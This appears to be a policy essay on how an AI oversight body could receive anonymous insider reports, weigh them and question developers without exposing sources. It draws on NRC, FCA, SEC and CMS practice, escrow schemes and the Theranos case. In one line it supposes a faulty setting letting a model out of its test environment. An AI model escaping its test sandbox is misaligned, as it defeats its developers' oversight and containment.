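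NASA's system works because a lesson about flying is useful even without names. Pilots anywhere can learn from a report that two crews misheard the same instruction, but a regulator can do little with a report that a company skipped a weapons test if it doesn't know which company. NASA's system also excludes accidents and crimes, and under the older rules NASA forwarded such reports with identifying details. Any intermediary with a similar exception should state it at the top of the form, so that insiders see it before they start typing.

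For AI, this approach would suit near misses that other developers could learn from, such as a faulty setting that let a model out of its test environment. It would not replace a channel for reporting misconduct. Sources would also be harder to hide because there would be far fewer reports. With only a handful of frontier developers, readers might guess which one a report was about, even after an analyst had deleted the name.

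Britain's CHIRP, a charity that takes confidential reports from aviation and shipping, comes closer to what an AI regulator needs. Like NASA, it publishes lessons with identifying details removed, but if the reporter agrees, it can also take up an individual concern with the company or regulator involved without naming the reporter. It does not normally act on reports from people who won't give their name even to CHIRP, because it can't check what they say.

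### Waiting for a second report

Some insiders would speak up if they knew a colleague would too. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed letting an insider deposit a report with a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed until someone else deposits a report about the same wrongdoer. Neither person knows who was first. Since the second person couldn't have copied the first, two similar accounts are also more convincing than if one had first appeared in a newspaper.

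A second report may never come. Ayres and Unkovic simulated harassment complaints at a university and found that nearly 75 percent of deposits never matched when release required two, and 97.1 percent never matched when it required three. They also found that an escrow can do harm by attracting people who would otherwise have complained openly. Under one set of assumptions, the escrow made an investigation of a given harasser 8 percent more likely if a tenth of victims would have complained openly without it, but 2 percent less likely if a fifth would have.

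The best-known real escrow did worse than the simulation. Callisto, a non-profit, lets American students record a sexual assault and name the attacker on condition that nobody acts until another student names the same person. Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* (2018) stated that 10 percent of deposits had matched since 2015, and 15 percent in the latest year. Deposits could still match later, so the final share may have been higher. The report also stated that survivors who visited the website were six times as likely to report an assault to their school or the police as those who did not, but people who are already thinking of reporting are more likely to visit such a website.

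An escrow fits harassment better than it fits a skipped safety test. A harasser may have many victims over many years, each with a separate story, whereas only six people knew about the test. Suppose each of the six has a 10 percent chance of reporting, independently of the others. A regulator with an ordinary inbox then has a 47 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. An escrow that releases reports only after two or more people make deposits has just an 11 percent chance of releasing anything. To reach 47 percent, the escrow would have to make each person about two and a half times as likely to report. If 40 people knew about the test, the chance of two or more deposits would be 92 percent, even if each person's chance of reporting stayed at 10 percent.

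So escrow works best for problems that many employees have seen, such as routinely rushed evaluations, and worst for facts known to only a few people, which a regulator is least likely to find by itself. It is also slow, and a company may release its model before a second person comes forward.

A second report does not help hide the first source either. If the company learns that two of the six have talked, its average suspicion of each of the six rises from 17 to 33 percent. Two sources can support each other's accounts, and an employer may hesitate to dismiss both, but the regulator should not reveal how many reports it has.

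Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, write that someone who accuses an employer may be little safer with one or two allies than with none. They suggest that a threshold of 50 might make more sense, but that threshold can't be met when only six people know. They also describe an attack that threatens every escrow, in which the accused deposits a fake report about themselves to see whether it triggers a release. To deter this, they tie each deposit to a real identity, which the authority learns once there is a match, so anyone who plants a fake report risks exposure. They also split each report among several organisations and require a majority to read it, so that a single dishonest or frightened custodian can't open it early.

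An escrow for AI staff should let people change their minds. An insider who deposits a report in January and learns in March that the launch is a week away needs to be able to send it to the regulator on their own.

### Psst and the AI Whistleblower Initiative

Psst, a non-profit, runs an escrow for technology and government workers. It began taking submissions in January 2025, according to CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025). An insider can talk to one of its lawyers for free immediately, or leave information in its encrypted "safe" and wait. When two deposits match, a lawyer contacts each person and asks whether they want advice, according to AIWI's *Psst* page. Nothing goes to a regulator automatically. Callisto now works in a similar way, with a confidential advocate contacting the matched survivors. This seems better than automatic release, because each person can find out how exposed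 they would be before deciding whether to go further.

Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that Psst still had only five employees in August 2025. They did the matching themselves, but Psst was developing software to take over. Jones does not say how many people had used the service.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has built tools for the safe. Its *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes ways for people to prove where they work without giving a name. In one, the insider sends an innocent-looking email, such as a grocery list with a hidden code, from a work address. The company's mail system automatically adds a digital signature, which proves that the message came from that company. But the email stays in the company's records, where an employer that knew about the trick could search for it. Another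 tool confirms that a LinkedIn account lists a verified work email without collecting the person's name, and it leaves no message on the employer's system.

The lab has also built software that splits encrypted reports among several servers and releases them only when enough match. Two reports match if they have the same company name and subject label, such as "AI safety". At a company with thousands of employees, matching reports might be about unrelated concerns, so someone still has to read them before treating one as support for the other.

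AIWI helps at an earlier stage, when people aren't sure they have anything to report. Through Third Opinion, an insider can ask a question without revealing confidential information or naming the company. AIWI and the insider choose suitable experts, and AIWI passes the question to them and returns their answers. If the insider is still worried, AIWI will help find a lawyer and, if necessary, money to pay for one. AI safety is a small field, and an expert might recognise the situation behind a question, so the insider should have the final say on who sees it.

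Koch's interview suggests why people need this kind of help. In a survey of staff at frontier AI companies, roughly half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk. None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it. More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55 percent did not know about their company's whistleblowing policy.

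AIWI sent the survey through its own contacts and also published an open invitation, so the answers don't represent AI staff in general. People who distrust the authorities may have been more willing to take part. But contacts of a whistleblower charity should be more likely than their colleagues to have heard of such a charity, so the 90 percent figure may understate the problem. For a new oversight body, the easiest way to improve intake may be to make sure AI staff know that it exists, whom to contact and what will happen to a report.

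### Proving that the employer knew

The main objection to anonymity is that it can later weaken a source's legal position. Suppose an engineer reports the skipped test in April without giving a name, the regulator writes to the company in May, and the company dismisses her in July for poor performance. She believes her manager guessed that she made the report. The manager replies that nobody knew who had made it, which is believable because she hid her identity. The NRC's threshold for retaliation claims creates the same difficulty.

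She first has to prove that she made the report, which is easy if she used a lawyer, who will have a signed and dated copy. It is harder if she used an inbox that deletes everything after three weeks. Deletion protects her from thieves and courts, but it may also destroy her only evidence. NASA's returned strip avoids this problem because the reporter keeps dated proof while the agency keeps no name. An AI oversight body could similarly give each source a digitally signed receipt with the date and a fingerprint of the report, a short code that anyone can compute from the exact text. She would need to keep the receipt and a copy of the report somewhere that her employer could not search.

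Neither a receipt nor a lawyer's copy proves what her manager believed. But the US Department of Labor's rules for complaints by nuclear workers and by employees who report securities fraud cover an employer that "knew or suspected" that the worker had reported. She can therefore rely on signs of suspicion, such as a manager's odd question, a sudden loss of access to files, or a search for the source in which her name came up. She should write these down with dates as they happen. If the oversight body makes companies disclose any attempt to identify a source, as UK regulators did with Barclays, it may also obtain evidence she could not have found herself.

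The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 goes further by protecting people who reported anonymously and were later identified, as long as they meet its other conditions. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. Under a rule like this, the dated receipt provides most of the evidence the worker needs.

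An anonymous source can also choose to identify herself. If colleagues already suspect her, her lawyer can write to the company and state that she made the report. The company can't then claim it didn't know she was the source, and any later punishment looks more like retaliation. But she can't undo this, and the letter does little about anything the company did before receiving it. Identifying herself makes sense only if the suspicion is already strong, and she, not the regulator, should make the decision, with legal advice.

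None of this helps a colleague whom the company wrongly suspects of reporting, like Dr C at West Suffolk Hospital. That person has no receipt because they made no report. The law should therefore protect anyone whom the employer punishes in the belief that they reported, as well as people who did.

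## Deciding whether an anonymous report justifies an inquiry

Officials who receive an anonymous report can't check whether its author was in a position to know, so they have to judge it by its contents. They can ask whether the details can be checked and fit the records they already hold, whether a second source exists, and how serious and imminent the harm is. The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* (2017) lists what its staff need to evaluate a tip: who did what, how, why and when, plus any documents. It also lists the tipster's name, but as optional.

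### Judging the contents

Suppose a regulator receives an anonymous report about the skipped weapons test. If the source complains only that the company's leaders are reckless, officials have nothing to check. But documents could disprove a claim that the team dropped the test before launch, or that the launch checklist has no entry for it. Some sources are vague because they don't know what a regulator needs, and a single question through a two-way inbox may get them to make specific claims.

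Officials can often test a precise claim against documents they already have, without the company noticing. Suppose a report says that a developer skipped the weapons test on its new model, and officials see that the developer published results for its last three models but none for this one. Officials could start with a 22 percent probability that the report is right, the share of reactor concerns that the NRC substantiated. If they would find such a gap in 80 percent of cases where a company had skipped the test and 10 percent of cases where it hadn't, the gap is eight times as likely if the report is right. Finding it raises the odds from 22:78 to 176:78, or a probability of 69 percent.

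Other details add almost nothing. If the report correctly names the head of the launch, the probability that the accusation is true stays near 22 percent, because anyone could have found that name online. An internal project name is better evidence, since it suggests that the author works at the company, but an employee with a grudge would know it too. Officials should not treat proof that the author is an insider as proof that the accusation is true.

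A second source helps only if it is independent, because one false rumour in a small company can lead five people to send sincere reports. Officials should also look for support where they won't alert anyone, such as in earlier reports in their own files, because everyone they telephone learns that somebody has talked.

The more serious the harm, the less certainty officials need before they act. If they would open an inquiry into a minor breach when a report had a 50 percent chance of being true, then a harm ten times as serious justifies an inquiry at 5 percent, provided the inquiry takes the same resources and puts the source at the same risk. The seriousness of a claim is a reason to check it quickly, but it doesn't make the claim more credible, because a liar can choose the most frightening accusation available.

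### A triage sequence

An AI oversight body could sort its reports in six steps. Each can fail in a way that a supervisor would notice.

1. Look for a date. Someone reads each new report within a day and moves any that mention an approaching launch to the front. This step is failing if officials keep reading about launches that have already happened.
2. List the claims that a document or a witness could prove wrong. If the summary describes the author instead ("seems credible", "sounds bitter"), the official has skipped this step.
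3. Compare the claims with the regulator's files and everything the company has published. A bad sign is an official asking the company for a document that was on its website all along.
4. Ask the source about whatever is still unclear. If officials close reports as too vague without having sent a question, they are throwing away good ones.
5. Look for independent support. Something has gone wrong if officials count two reports as two sources and later learn that both authors had read the same angry message.
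6. Decide with a colleague whether to open an inquiry, hold the report or close it, and write down the reason and a date for looking again. (The NRC leaves such decisions to a review board.) If a second report about the same company arrives and nobody can find the first, this step has failed.

Holding a report is often the right decision when the harm isn't imminent. A vague claim about rushed testing that means little by itself may matter a great deal if someone else describes the same problem a few months later.

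### How much suspicion the law requires

American agencies need very little evidence to demand records. Much of this freedom comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). A court had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and they had reported that they had complied. About four years later the FTC demanded detailed new reports, including prices and terms of sale back to 1944, although it had no evidence that anyone had disobeyed the order. Two companies refused and called the demand a fishing expedition.

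The Court assumed for argument's sake that it was one, and ruled for the FTC anyway. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a violation or "even just because it wants assurance" that there is none. The agency must have authority over the subject, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Court added that an inquiry could still be too sweeping, and that companies should first ask the agency to narrow a demand they think excessive.

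This ruling helps protect sources because the agency doesn't have to show that it suspects anything. If the law lets the agency ask out of what the Court called "official curiosity", it can defend a demand for test records without mentioning that an insider wrote to it.

Entering a building is harder. In September 1975, an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. The inspector said no and explained that the business had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant, which the inspector didn't have.

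Barlow refused to let the OSHA inspector into the employees' area, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). The Court held, five to three, that OSHA needed a warrant or its equivalent to inspect without the owner's consent. It made an exception for industries with a long history of close supervision, such as liquor and firearms, and expected most owners to keep consenting to inspections.

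The Court made inspection warrants much easier to get than criminal ones. An agency can either offer specific evidence of a violation, which may come from an employee's complaint, or show that it chose the business under a general inspection plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect.

To get a warrant based on a complaint, an agency may have to describe the complaint to a judge in a document that the company may later read. If the agency uses a neutral plan instead, the application only has to explain the plan and why it covers this business, so the agency can leave out the tip. Barlow asked the inspector about complaints before he asked about a warrant, and other owners will too. A plan really had selected his business, so the inspector could answer truthfully without endangering anyone.

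But the plan has to be real. The Court observed that OSHA's application hadn't described its programme or explained why Barlow's business fell within it. Later courts accepted better applications, and a U.S. Department of Justice brief cites one ruling that approved a plan based on high rates of lost workdays from injuries. A second Department of Justice brief describes a case in which the court refused employers a "broad-based inquiry" into how the agency had made and applied its plan. One judge dissented, arguing that a glance at a plan can't show whether officials applied it neutrally. A regulator that invented a plan to disguise a tip would mislead the judge, and the company might discover the tip if it got the inquiry this dissenter favoured.

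EU law gives officials less room to withhold their reasons. The European Commission must explain a binding demand for information and keep it proportionate to its purpose. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand to the cement maker HeidelbergCement in a competition case because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. For unannounced inspections in competition cases, EU courts also check whether the Commission already had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The AI Act similarly requires a request for information to state its legal basis and purpose.

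A vague letter protects the source but may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission doesn't have to disclose all its evidence when it asks a question, but it does need a reason it can state. Step three of the triage can supply one. If officials find that a developer published weapons-test results for three models but not for the fourth, they can ask about the missing results and give the gap as their reason. The reason is true, and anyone who read the company's website could have noticed the gap.

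### What insider reports have achieved

Some of the best evidence that insiders help regulators comes from accounting fraud cases. Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, studied 658 American enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, of which 148 involved a whistleblower. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, they linked a whistleblower's involvement to about $93 million more in penalties for the company and about 27 more months in prison for guilty executives. Regulators also started proceedings sooner in cases with a whistleblower.

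Employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, and statistical adjustments can't fully remove that effect. The sample also contains only cases where the government took action, so it can't show how many tips were wrong.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines more than a million internal reports by employees of roughly a thousand listed American companies. Companies where employees used the system more, by one standard deviation, had 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over the next three years. This is evidence against the common assumption that a company with many complaints must be in trouble, though better-run companies may simply attract more reports.

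Figures from the regulators are more recent but harder to interpret. According to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), the agency received 1,375 reports in the year to March 2026, 22 percent more than the year before. It closed 1,252 cases, some of them from earlier years, with these results:

| Result | Share of closed cases |
|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restrictions on a firm | 5% |
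| Other action to reduce harm, such as a visit or an information request | 37% |
| Informed the FCA's work without direct action | 53% |
| Did not indicate harm | 3% |
| Other, including duplicates and reports with very little detail | 2% |

The FCA adds the top two rows together and reports that 42 percent of cases led to direct action. This figure measures how often the FCA acted, which sometimes meant only asking the firm a question, not how often the reports were right.

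The FCA has since taken significant action more often. It did so in 56 of the 395 cases it closed in the second quarter of 2026, compared with eight cases in the same quarter of 2025 (Chmiel, 2026, *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold*). The share of cases that led to any direct action barely changed, at 43 percent. New reports then rose from 333 in the second quarter of 2026 to 414 in the third (Rhodes, 2026, *Andrew Gething Links FCA Whistleblowing Rise to 36.5% Surge*).

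The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips and more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. These figures don't give a meaningful success rate, because awards are often for tips from years earlier and only cases with penalties above $1 million qualify. The descriptions of individual awards are more helpful. In one case, an insider joined an investigation already under way, explained complicated transactions to the staff and helped them write narrower document requests, which saved them a lot of time.

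### Do anonymous reports invite abuse?

Anonymous reporters can lie at little risk, so it is reasonable to worry that an anonymous channel will attract many false reports motivated by grudges. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) has the largest set of figures on this, though the company sells reporting hotlines and so has an interest in their looking useful. It covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received through their internal systems in 2025. The median organisation confirmed, at least in part, 50 percent of the reports from people who gave their names and 34 percent of the anonymous ones.

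Anonymous reports were confirmed less often than named ones, but about a third were confirmed. At the median organisation, 55 percent of reports were anonymous. An organisation with all three median figures would confirm about 19 anonymous reports and 22 or 23 named ones out of every 100 it investigated to a conclusion. If it refused anonymous reports, it would lose almost half of the confirmed ones, except any that the senders were willing to resubmit under their names.

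Anonymity itself probably explains only part of the gap, because people tend to hide their names when they report things that are hard to prove. Across all the organisations, only 7 percent of reports of imminent threats were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 83 percent of all threat reports. Of the discrimination reports, 40 percent were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 32 percent overall. Discrimination can be harder to prove because it often depends on what a manager was thinking, whereas a threat may leave a message or a witness. Organisations confirmed 39 percent of reports made through web forms and 33 percent of those made by telephone hotline, even though web forms attract more anonymous reports.

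Another likely cause is that investigators can't reach the reporter. At the median organisation, only 31 percent of anonymous reporters returned to the system after sending their report. That was the highest figure in five years, but it still means most follow-up questions go unanswered.

The 34 percent figure may also be too high, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports probably end that way more often than named ones. If a fifth of anonymous reports did, investigators would confirm only 27 of every 100 they received. On the other hand, these companies were investigating themselves, and some will have failed to confirm a true report because it was embarrassing.

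None of these figures measures malice, because an unconfirmed report may be a lie, an honest mistake or a true account that nobody could prove. The figures also come from ordinary employers, where most complaints are about matters such as rudeness and unfair treatment, so an AI oversight body can't use them to estimate what share of reports about dangerous models will be accurate. The FCA's experience is mildly reassuring. 32 percent of its reporters in 2025/26 gave no contact details, yet it put only 5 percent of closed cases in the bottom two rows of its table. But that table doesn't separate anonymous reports from named ones.

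### Malicious, mistaken and mass-produced reports

A malicious report can be true. The letter at West Suffolk Hospital concerned a real error, whatever its author's motive. Officials should not let a suspected motive change how they check a claim, and should keep guesses about motive out of the file.

Deliberate lies are harder to punish when nobody knows who told them. The SEC warns that anyone who knowingly makes false statements to it may face criminal charges, and if it suspects a lie, it can demand the source's name from the lawyer who submitted the report. A body that accepts anonymous reports directly, without a lawyer who knows the source, can't make that threat, so it has to check the claims it receives and never punish anyone because of an anonymous report alone.

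Honest mistakes are likely in AI companies, where a person may see one part of a project and guess at the rest. An engineer who notices that her team's test has disappeared from the schedule may not know that an outside evaluator has taken it over. A mistake can also expose her. If she alone thought the test was due on 4 March, when it was scheduled for 5 March, a letter from officials to the company that repeated her date would identify her. A company could also plant different false details with different employees and wait to see which one appeared in a letter. Officials should therefore leave any detail they haven't confirmed out of their letters to the company, even if it looks harmless.

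Mass-produced reports were a problem before anyone used AI to write them. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of its 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. The agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year, nearly 19 percent more than in 2024, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*.

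Language models make it easy to produce thousands of plausible reports, each in a different style. It is unclear how much this is already happening. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) describes a steep rise in British workers bringing whistleblowing claims to employment tribunals. Suggested causes include better protection, worse management, and AI that helps people complain faster.

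Rejecting every report that sounds like a chatbot could exclude a careful source who used one to disguise her writing style. Officials can instead group reports that make the same claims, set aside those with nothing to check, and ask the remaining sources a question that an insider could answer from memory but an outsider would struggle with, such as which kinds of tests the launch checklist covers. If officials use a model to sort reports, they should run it on the regulator's own machines, and certainly not on those of a company the reports are about.

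Fluent detail in a report used to be some evidence of effort and knowledge, but it no longer is, because a language model can generate a convincing account of a meeting that never happened. This makes it more important to compare the report with documents the regulator already holds, since a model can't add entries to them.

People accused in a report also need protection, especially in a field where everyone may soon know that a regulator has asked about them. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential partly to protect people against unfounded charges. An oversight body can protect both the accused and the source by keeping its inquiry confidential and by asking broadly about a company's tests instead of singling out the manager the report blames.

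If the inquiry finds evidence against that manager, she should see it and have a chance to answer it. She usually doesn't need to know who first reported her, because the case should rest on documents and testimony that the regulator gathered itself. If the inquiry finds nothing, officials should record that next to the accusation, so that anyone who later opens the file will read both.

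## Opening the inquiry in a way that does not point to the source

Once officials decide that a report deserves an inquiry, they have to question the company, which will wonder what prompted them. They can try to hide that anyone made a report, or hide only the source's identity. Hiding the report protects the source better but takes more time and staff, so regulators often hide only the source's identity.

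### Seven ways to ask

Suppose a regulator wants proof that a developer skipped the weapons test, which six people know about directly and about thirty could infer from the launch checklist. Officials could:

1. add the question to an inspection already on the calendar;
2. visit without notice;
3. ask for every launch checklist since January, not just this one;
4. send the same question to every frontier developer;
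5. examine several launches and interview twenty people from different teams, so that the six don't stand out;
6. wait until the news has spread and more people could have reported it;
7. find the same problem another way, such as from a gap in the company's published test results, and ask about that.

Officials can combine these methods, for example by collecting all the launch checklists during an unannounced visit. The resource estimates below are rough judgments and depend on how many inspectors the regulator has.

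| Method | Speed | Precision | Staff | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled inspection | Waits for the next visit, perhaps months | High, if the inspector knows where to look | Little extra | The inspector skips the rest of the plan and goes straight to one file |
| Unannounced visit | Days | High for what is on site | A team for several days | The company has the right files ready, so somebody warned it |
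| Whole class of records | Weeks | Medium, since the key document is easy to miss or leave out | Many hours of reading | The company's lawyer offers "the one you're really after" |
| Same question to every company | Weeks or months | Low, because the wording has to suit all of them | One set of answers to read per company | Only one company gets follow-up questions |
| Wider sample of cases or people | Days or weeks | High | Several times as many interviews | One interview lasts two hours and the others twenty minutes |
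| Waiting | Slowest | Unchanged | None | The company launches, or deletes the records, first |
| Finding the fact independently | Unpredictable | High, if it works | Skilled analysts | Officials can't explain why they looked there |

Several of these failures happen after the first question. An official may disguise the first letter well and then reveal the subject of the report in the second. If the company sends sixty checklists and the official writes back the next morning about number 41, the company can guess which one prompted the inquiry, and requesting the other 59 no longer protects the source. It would be better to wait a week or two and ask about five of them, including number 41.

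### How the NRC receives and assigns a report

The NRC has unusually detailed public rules for this work. The main ones are in *Management of Allegations* (2024), a directive that its staff must follow. Its *Allegation Manual* (2016) contains more practical advice.

Any NRC employee can receive a report, in person, by phone or in writing, and the agency sets no minimum standard of evidence. The employee should pass the report to an allegation coordinator within five days and keep no copy. Staff don't accept anything "off the record". If a caller refuses to give contact details, the employee writes down any number that appears on the phone's display, tells the caller, and asks whether the NRC may use the number if it urgently needs more information. A caller who hoped to be anonymous therefore learns only after dialling that the NRC has recorded their number. An AI oversight body that records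 callers' numbers should say so next to its phone number.

Staff generally don't check whether the report is true or discuss it with the company until a review board has met. This keeps a conscientious inspector from going to the pump that same afternoon and asking about it.

The Allegation Review Board consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other responsible official. It normally meets within 30 days after a report arrives. If the report alleges deliberate wrongdoing, an investigator and a lawyer should also attend. The board considers how dangerous the problem would be if the report were true, then chooses how to look into it. If the report is still open after six months, the board normally meets again, and then about every four months.

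### Inspecting or writing to the company

The board's main choice is between sending the NRC's own inspectors and asking the company to investigate itself. Under the NRC's manual, staff check whether the next routine inspection covering the subject is soon enough. If it isn't, they consider whether a resident inspector, an NRC employee who works at the plant, could look sooner.

An inspection can completely conceal that someone reported a concern, because nobody at a plant finds it odd to see the resident inspector in a meeting. The inspectors' documents should describe the problem without mentioning that anyone reported it. An inspector needs a senior official's approval to tell the company that a report prompted an inspection.

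The NRC also tells inspectors about open reports at the plants they visit, including reports someone else is handling, but leaves out the sources' names. An inspector who is there for another reason may then notice something useful. No AI developer has a resident inspector, so an AI oversight body would find this method hard to copy.

A written request is much less discreet. The letter contains an allegation number, a description of the concern and a request that the company investigate and reply, usually within 30 days. The company therefore knows the concern came through the allegation programme, and only the identity of the person who raised it can stay hidden.

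Even so, the NRC wants its staff to use these requests "whenever possible and appropriate". The company can usually act fastest, and its answer shows how it treats employees' concerns. Outside emergencies, however, staff generally don't send a request if any of these conditions applies:

- The letter can't include enough detail without identifying the source, unless the source understands the risk and doesn't object.
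- The company could use what it learns from the letter to compromise an inspection or investigation.
- The report accuses senior managers or the people who would receive the letter.
- The information came from another government agency that doesn't want the company to have it.

The first condition would rule out most letters about the skipped weapons test. When a letter can't safely include enough detail, the manual tells the NRC to inspect the matter itself, or to send a vaguer letter and get the missing details by inspection. An AI oversight body without inspectors can do neither, and will be tempted to put the details in the letter.

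Before sending a request, NRC staff make a reasonable effort to tell the source. They consider any objection but can still send the request. An objection carries the most weight if the source has already complained to the company without a satisfactory result. In that case, the NRC normally doesn't send the request.

### What the letter leaves out

When NRC staff write to a company about a concern, they summarise it in their own words and normally don't attach anything the source wrote. They also ask the company to show the letter only to people who need it. If the company needs someone's name to investigate, staff give it by phone rather than in the letter.

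The manual says that if the source has already complained inside the company and doesn't object to a request, the letter should explain what was wrong with the company's first response. This makes it harder for the company to send the same answer again, but it seems risky because it points to whoever made the earlier complaint. The doctors at West Suffolk Hospital who had objected openly became suspects in this way. A source who agrees to a letter may not realise that it will mention the earlier complaint, so an AI oversight body should show her that passage before sending the letter.

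Sometimes a manager reads the letter, guesses who made the report and asks whether the company may interview that person. Under the NRC's manual, staff reply that the agency will "neither confirm nor deny" that a specific person contacted it, and that the company can talk to anyone it needs to. If the manager wants more detail, the coordinator may privately ask the source for it, but won't tell the manager about that conversation.

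This answer works only if officials give it every time, including when nobody has reported anything. Bill Barlow's inspector could truthfully say there had been no complaint, but if inspectors say "no" whenever it is true, an owner who hears "I can't comment" will know that somebody complained.

Some of the manual's precautions are simple. Staff may use plain envelopes and rental cars when dealing with sources who have a confidentiality agreement. A source who visits an NRC office for an interview shouldn't sign the visitors' log, because operators' employees often visit too and could see the name.

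When workers say that colleagues are afraid to raise safety concerns, the manual suggests interviewing people from both the affected group and a group that nobody has complained about. The second group gives the NRC a comparison and makes the first less conspicuous. The NRC won't tell the company, or even the source, whom it interviewed.

### Checking the answer and closing the report

NRC staff have to verify part of the company's reply, for instance by looking up a procedure it cites, repeating a calculation or sending an inspector. If the reply is poor, they can ask again or do the work themselves. If a company keeps sending poor replies, the NRC can temporarily stop asking it to investigate.

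NRC staff close a report only after they have decided whether each concern is valid, or the board and the coordinator agree that there isn't enough information to tell. The source normally gets a letter explaining the findings. If she thinks they are wrong, the board meets again, and she should normally get a reply within 30 days. The NRC aims to finish with simple safety concerns within six months, but an AI developer might release two models in that time.

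### How well the NRC's programme works

The NRC received between 170 and 270 reports a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. That is not many for a whole industry, and most sites account for only a few. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists two reports about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire between January 2022 and June 2026. A company that so rarely hears of a report will study the letter closely.

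The number of reports at a plant can also jump from one year to the next. St. Lucie, the Florida plant where the NRC confirmed that workers were discouraged from speaking up, had four reports in 2023, 21 in 2024 and three in 2025. Of its 35 reports over the whole period, the NRC counts nine as substantiated and leading to a violation or other regulatory action. Some of the nine may concern the same problem, and recent reports may still be open.

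The NRC's Office of Investigations, which handles deliberate wrongdoing and retaliation, opened 90 cases in the year to September 2025, up 9 percent from the year before, and closed 98, up 20 percent (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise*, 2026). These investigations are conspicuous because operators know they go through the allegation programme. But the NRC also uses the programme to track suspected wrongdoing that its own inspectors notice, so an investigation doesn't prove that a worker talked. An AI oversight body could easily do the same by giving every inquiry the same kind of reference number, whatever started it.

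The most obvious criticism of the programme is that it often asks the accused company to investigate itself. Sources object to this too, and the manual's reply is that the company's account is only one piece of evidence and the NRC reaches its own conclusion. That is reasonable for a leaking valve, which an inspector can examine, but less convincing for a disputed decision in a meeting, because the company chooses whom to interview and writes up what they said.

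Relying on routine inspections has a different weakness, because inspectors can get used to a bad practice. In the 1990s, an engineer, George Galatis, complained about how the Millstone plant in Connecticut moved its used fuel. The NRC's inspector general found in 1995 that agency staff had known about the practice and failed to regulate it properly. The NRC has changed its programme a good deal since then. But if officials add an insider's question to a routine inspection, they should make sure the inspector hasn't already approved whatever the insider is complaining about.

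### Complaint inspections in health care

In the United States, state inspectors visit nursing homes about once a year for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and again when a serious complaint comes in. Both kinds of visit are unannounced, and under federal law anyone who warns a home when its regular inspection will be can be fined. If a complaint suggests residents are in immediate danger, inspectors must go within days. The least urgent complaints can wait for the next regular visit, when questions about them look routine.

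CMS's *State Operations Manual*, which contains the instructions for these inspectors, has an example of how much to reveal on arrival. If someone complains that the kitchen serves hot meals cold, the inspectors tell the administrator that they have come about dietary requirements, without mentioning cold food. This helps protect the person who complained, and it gives the kitchen less chance to fix the problem just for that day.

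Inspectors can also examine more cases than the complaint mentions. If a daughter complains that her mother fell and nobody called a doctor, they can ask for the records of ten residents who fell, including the mother. The staff then can't easily tell which case started the inquiry. The other nine records also help show whether the home made the mistake once or makes it routinely. An AI oversight body could do the same by examining a company's last five launches instead of only the one the insider reported.

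The larger sample takes more staff time, and it disguises nothing if the inspectors spend all morning on one resident. A visit outside the usual yearly cycle also looks like a response to a complaint, however vaguely the inspectors explain it. This is often tolerable in a nursing home, because the complaint could have come from a resident, a relative, a visitor or any of the staff. Outsiders rarely know about an AI developer's internal tests, so if the company learns that somebody complained about one, it will look for an insider. An AI oversight body therefore has more reason than a nursing home inspector to hide that anyone complained.

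### Theranos

Theranos was a California company that claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung worked in its laboratory and resigned in April 2014, after about six months, because she thought the results were unreliable. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, describes what happened next in *Bad Blood* (2018).

By June 2015 Theranos suspected that Cheung was talking to Carreyrou. A man waited for her outside her new workplace and handed her a letter in which the company's lawyers threatened to sue her. The envelope had her temporary address on it, which hardly anyone knew, and she feared that someone was following her.

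In September Cheung wrote to CMS, which also oversees medical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived within days. The complaint probably helped prompt the visit, but one was nearly due anyway, because laboratories are inspected about every two years and Theranos's last inspection had been in late 2013. CMS later described the visit as both a routine recertification and a complaint inspection, so it didn't keep the complaint secret for long.

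Disguising the visit could have done little to protect Cheung, because the company had already singled her out as a newspaper's source. Every method in the table has this limit. If the company suspects someone before the regulator has asked anything, that person needs a lawyer and protection against retaliation more than a carefully worded letter.

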